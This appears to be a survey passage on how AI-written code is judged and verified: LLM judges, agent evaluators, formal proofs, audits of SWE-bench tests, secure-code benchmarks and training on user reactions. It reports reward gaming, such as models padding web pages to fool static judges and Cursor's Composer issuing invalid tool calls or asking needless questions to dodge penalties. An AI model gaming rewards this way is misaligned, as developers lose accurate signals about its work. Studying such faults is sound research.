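Ties are the likely reason. People may find two pages equally good, but scores based on 26 items will seldom be exactly equal, so most human ties would count as disagreements. Suppose people prefer model A's page on 30% of tasks, prefer model B's on 20%, and call the other half ties. Suppose also that the judge never declares a tie, matches people's choice on three-quarters of the tasks where they have a preference, and splits the ties evenly between A and B. It would then agree with people on only 37.5% of tasks. But it would pick A on 52.5% of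 all tasks, and over 671 tasks that small lead would put A ahead about 90% of the time.

This example uses invented numbers, but it shows that both results can be true of the same judge and why ranking models well is weak evidence that a judge will make a good reward. GRPO depends on single comparisons, and pages by one model may be closer in quality than pages by different models.

The two judge models agreed with each other more than with people. Their rankings differed on at most one of the 28 pairs, but both are Qwen models and could make the same mistakes.

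### Clicking through the page

A judge that sees only code and screenshots must infer how a page behaves. Screenshots miss menus and messages that appear only after a click, and code for checking a form can look convincing even if no button calls it. When the Qwen Team used such judges as the reward, the model learned to raise its scores by padding pages with more and more styling and behaviour code. Extra length could similarly raise a program's score from CodeScaler.

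The team's alternative was a judge that tries out the page.

1. A planning model reads the checklist and a description of the page's controls, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. Software carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

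Unused code does not change what happens after a click, so the model gains much less from padding. In training, the pages stayed stable in length and had higher test scores than with the static judges. The protection is probably incomplete, since the judge still receives the source code.

The planner has to choose all the actions before it sees the result of any. The Qwen Team preferred this because an agent that decides after each click costs more, and its early mistakes can lead to later ones. But the plan cannot adapt, so if an unexpected notice covers the page after the first click, the remaining clicks may test nothing.

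To test whether the judge could improve a model, the team had the judge choose the best of four pages for each request, then trained an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people, and its rating rose from 1509 to 1545 on an automated benchmark. That 36-point gain is slightly larger than the biggest difference, about 30 points, that the team saw when they repeated parts of the evaluation. The human-graded result is better evidence because the automated benchmark uses the same kind of judge.

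### Agents that grade a whole project

NL2Repo is a benchmark of 104 tasks in which an agent must build a complete software project from a written description. Projects that meet the same description can differ in design and break in different places, so a fixed set of tests may miss their faults. The Qwen Team therefore had another agent grade the projects. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, checks the project against each item and gives an overall score.

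The benchmark includes the original projects' tests, which the team used to check the evaluator. They collected up to four versions of the project for each task, written by different models, and recorded how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the version that passed the most tests. They revised the evaluator's instructions whenever they found a recurring fault.

| Version of the instructions | Main change | Best project picked | Average loss |
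|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and run tests | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Try the project as a whole | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Do not repair or defend the project | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
| 5 | Follow long lists of detailed rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The last column is the difference in test scores between the best project and the one the evaluator picked, averaged over all tasks.

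The original instructions asked the evaluator to review the code. It often read the code without running anything, so plausible but wrong code passed. Once it began running tests, it mostly tested single functions, and a project that failed as soon as it started could still get a good score.

Other faults arose because the evaluator did not keep to its role. It sometimes repaired the project before grading it, which hid the bugs. It sometimes ran the tests supplied by the agent under evaluation instead of writing its own. It also excused failures by arguing that the project's behavior was acceptable. With the faulty sum program, for example, it could argue that the task only covered lists of positive numbers. Such arguments are occasionally right, because task descriptions leave some choices open, but an evaluator that accepts them too readily will pass almost any project.

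The team concluded from the fifth version that the evaluator performs worse when given too many rules. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. When they tried a newer Qwen model with the fourth version, its results varied by about ten points between runs, which is more than the drop from the fourth version to the fifth. Between the first version and the fourth, the evaluator picked the best project more often, but its average loss did not improve because its mistakes were worse. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, did better on both measures with the fourth version of the instructions, picking the best project 70.4% of the time with an average loss of 5.2 points.

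Picking the best of four is easier than deciding whether a project is good enough. Under the instructions, a score of 8 is a pass, but projects that Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher passed an average of only 61.5% of the original tests. Although some of those tests may check for details missing from the description, the figure suggests that the evaluator approved many projects with serious faults.

The evaluator had a modest effect as a filter for training data. A smaller Qwen model's score rose from 11.4 to 23.5 after training to imitate 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had passed, and to 21.6 after training on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8. In that last run, the score varied between 21.2 and 24.8 across saved versions of the model, so the 1.9-point gap between filtered and random attempts could be partly chance.

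### Specification, program and proof

Formal verification can establish what a program does on every input. It needs a specification (an exact statement of what the program must do) and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and the meaning of the code.

For the sum task, let *P*(*L*) be the positive numbers in the list *L*, in ascending order. A specification for the function *f* could be

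$$\text{if } P(L)\text{ has at least three items, then } f(L)=P(L)_1+P(L)_2+P(L)_3$$

The first half is a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and the second half is a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. If there are only two positive numbers, the precondition is not met and the function may do anything. Anyone who wanted an error message in that case would have to add it to the specification.

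The repaired program removes zeros and negative numbers, sorts what remains and adds the first three. A proof follows the same steps. The removal leaves exactly the positive numbers, sorting them gives *P*(*L*), and adding the first three gives the required sum. A proof for the faulty program would have to show that the three lowest numbers in any such list are positive. That is false for [-5, 1, 2, 3], so no valid proof exists.

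Now suppose the author of the specification forgets the word "positive". With *S*(*L*) for the whole list in ascending order, the specification becomes

$$\text{if } L\text{ has at least three items, then } f(L)=S(L)_1+S(L)_2+S(L)_3$$

The faulty program meets this specification for every list, and the checker accepts the proof. The repaired program cannot be proved because it returns 6 for [-5, 1, 2, 3], where the specification requires -2. One missing word has produced both a false positive and a false negative, although the checker made no mistake. It compares the program only with the specification, not with the original request. Neither specification requires the function to leave the caller's list in its original order, so a proof that a program meets either one would not rule out that fault.

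*P³* (2026) explains that Lean requires an explicit proof, while Dafny and Verus pass annotations in the program to an automatic solver. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. A common annotation is the loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. The loop keeps a pair of values, the remaining digits and the result so far. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. The proof shows, for all numbers, that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so the result must be right when no digits remain.

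Failed proofs can also guide a repair. In this system, Lean first tries a fixed series of automatic steps. When they fail, it leaves the exact statement it could not prove. An agent then works on that statement and receives the errors from each attempt.

### How often models write verified programs

Success rates depend heavily on how much the model is given. DafnyBench supplies the program and specification, and the model only fills in missing annotations. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best DafnyBench result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the model has to write both the program and the proof. On one set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus.

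VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust contest problems published in May 2026, measures each step separately. GPT-5.5 had the best result on each step at the time, with one attempt per problem.

| The model receives | It must write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Program | 92.18% |
| Description | Specification | 48.31% |
| Specification and program | Verus proof | 13.95% |
| Description | All three | 5.29% |

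Proofs were the main obstacle in May but no longer were by October. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for a company that makes verification tools, translated all 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof and a total of $1,792. When the researchers tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first on each theorem and used Opus only where Luna failed, they again got every proof, for a total of $643.

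Opus had an easier setting than GPT-5.5 had in May. It worked as an agent that could test drafts in Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions for the official check, though 71% of its proofs passed on the first submission. Even so, proving that a given program meets a given specification has become routine for problems of this size.

The official check also blocked some obvious forms of reward hacking. The agent could not change the program or the theorem, use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add assumptions, since it could then have assumed the result.

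Success is much rarer when a model starts from a description alone. In November, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verified but Vacuous* that their system had a success rate of 7.79% on 687 VeriContest problems. The previous best was GPT-5.5's 5.51%, although the two systems had different amounts of time and help. Results varied even more among the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). Given five attempts at each of 11 problems, Gemma 4-31B wrote a verified Dafny program for up to six, while five of the seven models tested never succeeded.

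These studies used older models than Opus 5.5, so current rates are probably higher. But GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for only 48.31% of the problems, which would limit its overall success even if it could prove everything.

### Proofs that establish too little

A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for writing Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked such things as whether these programs always finish, but had proved no general statement about their answers. A sum function without a postcondition could return 37 for every list and still pass.

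The researchers suggest a quick check that rejects a program unless at least one postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification. The check catches missing postconditions, but it can also reject good ones written directly into the program, and it doesn't test whether the definition is right. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that always returns 0 meets it.

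Their own system applies this check to every program, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest problems still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is specifications that did not match the task, although faulty tests could explain some failures.

One remedy is to test the specification itself. VeriContest includes correct results that a specification must accept and altered ones that it must reject. For the list [-5, 1, 2, 3], a specification of the sum task should accept 6 and reject -2. The version without "positive" does the opposite, so this example would expose it. But as with ordinary tests, someone has to think of trying a negative number. The method also can't handle every specification. When Serbanuta and colleagues used it to check their 1,007 translations, it validated 658. For the rest, they relied on reviews by an agent, some of which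 covered only samples.

Another approach is to prove narrower properties that many programs share, such as never reading outside the memory set aside for a list. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and that the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs are valuable, although a secure library can still return wrong answers.

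Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the assumptions behind them. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the VeriContest results also suggest this. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, people review and approve what the software should do, Verus checks the proof, and tests cover what can't be proved. In the sum task, reviewers would no longer need to find the missing line in the program, but they would need to notice if the specification left out the word "positive".

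## Checking the tests against expert engineers, 2023 to 2026

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the benchmark's tests. In 2023, researchers began checking the tests in the best-known benchmarks, first by adding more tests and later by asking experienced engineers to read the tests. They found many that accept wrong code and many others that reject correct code.

### More tests for HumanEval

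Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted an average of 9.6 tests per exercise in HumanEval, or 7.3 excluding four exercises that have more than 100 tests each. Their software, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764.1.

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, then proposes new inputs that might expose mistakes, about 30 per exercise.
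2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce up to 1,000 more.
3. The reference solution runs on every input, and its output becomes the expected answer.

The researchers also wrote preconditions, such as *n* > 0, for 83 exercises to filter out inputs the functions were never meant to receive. In the sum task, changing the 1 in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] to 0 would expose the faulty program, which returns 5 for the new list instead of 9. But someone who read "positive" as describing the input might write a precondition that filters out this list.

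GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the extra tests, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. The ranking of models also changed, with Phind-CodeLlama scoring slightly lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) but higher on the new ones (67.1% against 63.4%).

One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the items that two lists share, in ascending order. It sorted the items but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The program still passed the original tests because its results happened to come out sorted. Using [6, 8, 1] for both lists reveals the mistake.

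Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because a condition lacks brackets. In the third step, that wrong result would have become the expected answer, and correct programs would have failed the test. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

Most of the new tests were redundant. With about 16 selected tests per exercise, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its result with all 764. How the tests were chosen mattered more than how many there were. GPT-4's score fell only to 86.0% with tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set ran, but it fell to 78.7% with tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs.

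### Screening SWE-bench by hand

SWE-bench tasks use the tests that programmers wrote for the original fix, and the agent sees only the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience examined 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer excluded the task.

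In one task, a user reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores an option called *copy*. To pass, the function must issue a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers later chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The screening excluded 68.3% in all, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from removing hard tasks.

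Excluding a task because of one person's rating probably removed many sound tasks, which OpenAI accepted in order to have more confidence in the rest. But the ratings covered only faults that make a task unfair to the agent. Developers had only a free-text comment for reporting tests that were too easy to pass, so the screening provided much less information about wrong code that the tests accept.

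### What maintainers would merge

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that problem in a study published in March 2026. It hired four maintainers (programmers who decide which changes enter a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the main comparison, METR used only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as failures.

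The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches came from people. They would have merged 68% of these. To account for this strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with mergeable patches for 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

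The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, because METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That figure comes from only 47 human patches and could easily be 13 points too high or too low. With a baseline of 55%, METR's averages give a gap of about 16 points, and with 81%, about 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

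Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection:

- The patch did not fix the reported problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false positives of the tests, while the third concerns something the tests were never designed to measure. The main change between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them but had poor code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

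METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt, with no chance to revise its patch after a review as a human contributor normally would, and better prompts might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks as they usually do, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

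Tests can check some of what maintainers ask for. *SWE-Gate* (2026) is a benchmark of 303 repair tasks from 75 projects. It has one set of tests for the requested behaviour and another for requirements, such as compatibility, that maintainers raised during code review.

Readability is harder to measure automatically. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving code on four models. One technique repeatedly gave the model reports from a static analyser, a program that looks for likely problems without running the code. The analyser then reported fewer problems, but a language model acting as judge rated the code lower for all four models. Such judges have biases, so this doesn't prove that the code became worse, but a falling count of reported problems is weak evidence that code has improved.

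### Hard tasks with faulty tests

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

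| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The tests for a task from the code-checking tool pylint are narrow because they import a function named *get_annotation*, which the task description does not mention. A working fix that uses any other name fails. The tests for a task from the mathematics library SymPy are wide because they cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed, but the agent receives the description of only one.

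METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The main explanation is that OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure. If the 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. With 27 tasks, METR's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

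The two groups also counted different things. METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written, and such a patch may be wrong even if the tests are unfair. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some valid solution, even if no agent had written that solution.

OpenAI's second argument against the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an *edit_only* parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1.

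By 1 September 2026, according to Kadam, the top score had risen to 97.00%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. The leading system must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. Some agents may infer a hidden requirement from a project's conventions, but many of these passes probably depend on having seen the fix, so the score is poor evidence of how the system would do on a new bug.

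### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. It found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. In another, the tests predate a bug fix in the project and require the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so correct code fails.

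OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
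- Thin tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description calls for one space but whose hidden test requires two.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It called instead for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. Tests from a pull request are written to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

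Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Other developers therefore can't recalculate their scores to exclude the broken tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with audit results and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score for that part. The same rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check at all.

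### People and agents as auditors

The SWE-Bench Pro audit also compared human and automated reviewers. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Codex-based agents then investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

| | Agents, with a researcher's final decision | Engineers |
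|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was thin tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The largest difference was in thin tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. One possible reason is that strict tests leave behind failed attempts that look correct, while to recognise a thin test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong program that would pass it.

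The engineers' higher count does not prove that they were more accurate, because no third group settled the disagreements. The two reviews were also not fully independent, since engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion. OpenAI interprets the agents' lower count as caution, since they found the same broad types of fault but missed some that the engineers saw.

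Both groups examined only the tasks that the filter had selected, so the audit provides little evidence about the other 445. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but thin tests tend to produce passes, so more thin tests may remain among the unreviewed tasks. The LessWrong audit, which used a random sample, found such tests common.

Training collections with hundreds of thousands of tasks are too large for five engineers to check each task, so the Qwen Team use their filtering agent to look for unclear descriptions and mismatched tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, they compared its verdicts with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of tasks approved by the agent that people also approved, and recall is the share of tasks approved by people that the agent also approved. Each verdict is the majority of three runs with the same Qwen-Max model.

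| Information given to the judge | Clear description: precision | Clear description: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and project only | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Examples of past judgments added | 100.0% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Examples and reference fix added | 100.0% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The agent recognised clear descriptions well but was less reliable about tests. In the last version, people disagreed with about a quarter of its approvals. Seeing the reference fix led it to approve more good tasks but also more bad ones, perhaps because tests written for a fix look reasonable to someone who has just read it. The sample was small. The recall figures suggest that people considered the tests a good match for only 47 tasks, so the versions' results differ by only a few tasks.

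Tests that researchers add to make a benchmark stricter also need checking. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django, all of which pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers first labelled a patch wrong if it failed SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests. They then reviewed the labels with the help of language-model agents and changed 11. Eight of these patches had been labelled wrong but were correct, seven because an added test required a detail that the issue does not specify and one because the test was broken. The other three had been labelled correct but mishandled inputs that the strengthened tests did not cover.

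### Code that works but is not secure

Users notice a missing feature when they run a program, but they may not notice a security hole until someone attacks it. They seldom mention security in requests, so an agent has to recognise the need for it. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested whether agents do this by scoring the same code for both function and security.

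The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in projects written in seven languages. For each one, the researchers removed the code around the vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again from a description that covers only what the code should do. They removed code at three scales (a function, a file and a larger part of the project), which gives 450 tasks. One set of hidden tests checks the features, and another attacks the running program.

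The security tests needed auditing too. Many of the existing tests for these vulnerabilities searched the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Security experts rewrote them to check the program's behavior. Each new test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. It also had to fail when the researchers pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments.

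The six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Every task involves a place where a real project had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how much everyday code is insecure. But most of the programs that passed the functional tests were open to attack, so passing those tests is little evidence that code is secure.

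In one task, the agent had to write code that imports an archive of settings files. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its importer passed all 14 functional tests. The importer failed all four security tests because it used a default loader that lets an uploaded file create objects of any type. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

Results depended on the type of weakness. The table gives the average over the six models.

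| Type of weakness | What the code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep file access inside the allowed directories | 24.3% |
| Injection | Prevent user input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Load outside data without creating dangerous objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may perform an action | 18.3% |
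| Input validation | Reject unacceptable input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold private data | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues observe that the models did best where protection is part of careful programming, such as checking the length of a list before reading from it, and worst where protection depends on a policy the description never states, such as which data are private.

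The researchers then added a sentence to every task asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure programs rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The programs worked almost as often as before, so these models could often have written secure code the first time but had not done so without being asked. The reminder did little to prevent information exposure and forged requests, because the agent still had to work out which data to withhold and which addresses to refuse.

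## User reactions as a training signal, 2025 to 2026

When a request leaves out a requirement, the user can often supply it after seeing the first attempt. They undo the change, complain, or rephrase the request. Coding tools can record these reactions as people work, and developers have begun to train models on them. This feedback comes from the person whose intent matters, and developers don't have to pay raters for it.

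### What a reaction can mean

Suppose a user asks an agent for the sum function and gets the faulty program that ignores the word "positive". Each possible reaction has more than one explanation.

| Reaction | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the edit | The code is right | The user tried only positive numbers |
| Undoes the edit | The code is wrong | The user no longer needs the function |
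| Complains | The agent made a mistake | The request was unclear |
| Repeats the request | The agent misunderstood | The connection failed the first time |
| Starts another task | The user is satisfied | The user has not checked yet |

Complaints carry more information than the other reactions because they are in words. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), researchers inferred developers' satisfaction from the wording of their prompts to Cider Chat, an assistant in Google's internal code editor. They sampled 372 users who had each made more than ten requests in nine weeks. That rule excluded people who were only trying the tool, but also anyone who gave up after a few bad answers.

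### Votes between two programs

In public arenas, users judge answers directly. A user makes a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The votes have the same form as the comparisons in RLHF, and arenas usually use the same preference formula as RLHF to rank the models.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected programmers' votes inside a code editor. Programmers saw two suggested completions and accepted one with a keystroke, or ignored both and kept typing. In three months the tool served over 4.5 million suggestions and received 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions. The median vote took seven seconds, which is enough time to compare two short completions but not to test them.

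The resulting ranking of ten models correlated at 0.62 with a ranking from votes on coding conversations, but at no more than 0.10 with three automatically graded benchmarks. Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes capture something the benchmarks miss. With only ten models, however, a correlation of 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tasks also differed, so the use of human judges may not fully explain the gap.

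Another arena, *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), lets people run the programs before they vote. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery look equally reasonable as code, but only one produces a working page. The site displays both results together so that voters don't simply favour the faster model. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had been run, and used them to test automated judges. Most judges agreed with the voters more often when also given the results of running the code.

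Running the code does not always produce a clear winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) classifies 41% of the comparisons in BigCodeArena as near-ties, compared with 17.6% in an arena for general conversation. It attributes the difference partly to voters weighing many qualities, including readability, efficiency and the look of the interface.

The largest arenas focus on web pages. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* opened in December 2024 and gathered over 80,000 votes. Its successor, Code Arena, has models build a whole web application in steps. Arena's (2026) leaderboard of 19 June listed 391,241 votes on 90 models. Companies use these rankings to advertise their models and to check their training. For instance, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3.7-Max partly with the judge that clicks through pages, and report that it entered Code Arena in fourth place.

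### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains its coding agent, Composer, on customers' reactions during their daily work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They use real customers because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A training environment can reproduce a project's files and commands, but a simulated user may react differently from a real one.

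The process runs in a cycle of about five hours.

1. Customers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor updates the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of benchmarks, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become worse.
5. If the results are good, customers receive the new version and the cycle starts again.

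Because the cycle is short, the model learns from behavior it would still produce. RLTF had refreshed its store of programs for the same reason. Individual reactions are unreliable, so each update needs a very large number of them.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different customers. According to the company's own figures, agent edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often with the newly trained version, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of customers or the margin of error, or say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could have reduced complaints even if the code was no better. Nobody checked the kept edits for correctness as part of the comparison.

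Composer also learned to game the reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples did not directly affect the weights, but training made failed real attempts less likely, and invalid calls could take their place. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

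The second was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a possible penalty for a risky edit by asking a question first. Composer asked more and more questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

Penalising every question would also have been wrong, because some are useful. In the sum task, for example, an agent could usefully ask what should happen when a list has only two positive numbers. Agents may already ask too few questions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of its turns.

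Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. The second case offers limited support for this. The reward built from users' reactions had encouraged Composer's needless questions, and Cursor discovered them by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

### Short written hints in Composer 2.5

A user's reaction usually covers everything the agent has just done, which can include hundreds of commands. If one command was a mistake, a single score for the whole run does little to identify it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method, which the company used for the version it released in May 2026.

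In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and carries on successfully. The error hardly affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint before the message with the bad call, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. For that message only, Cursor then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards its probabilities with the hint. Afterwards the model should choose the right tool without the hint.

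Cursor has not identified who or what writes the hints. Its announcement uses only the phrase "we construct a short hint". In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes the method as teaching the model to coach itself, but he doesn't name the writer either. Software or a language model probably writes most of them, because a program could fill in a list of tools automatically and a training run produces far more messages than people could annotate.

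Hints can come from later events in the same run instead of from people, as in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026). In one case, an agent invents a customer's personal details and searches for them, and the reply says only that no such user exists. A hint based on the rest of the run directs the correction to the point where the agent made up the details. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly uses a model that has read a critique to teach the same model without the critique.

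The method resembles ILF, the 2023 experiment in which people explained faults in failed programs. Both use written feedback during training that the finished model doesn't need. But ILF trained only on repairs that passed the tests, which limited the harm from bad explanations. Composer 2.5 learns directly from the hinted probabilities. The reward for the whole run still applies, but no test checks the hinted message itself, so a misleading hint could do more damage.

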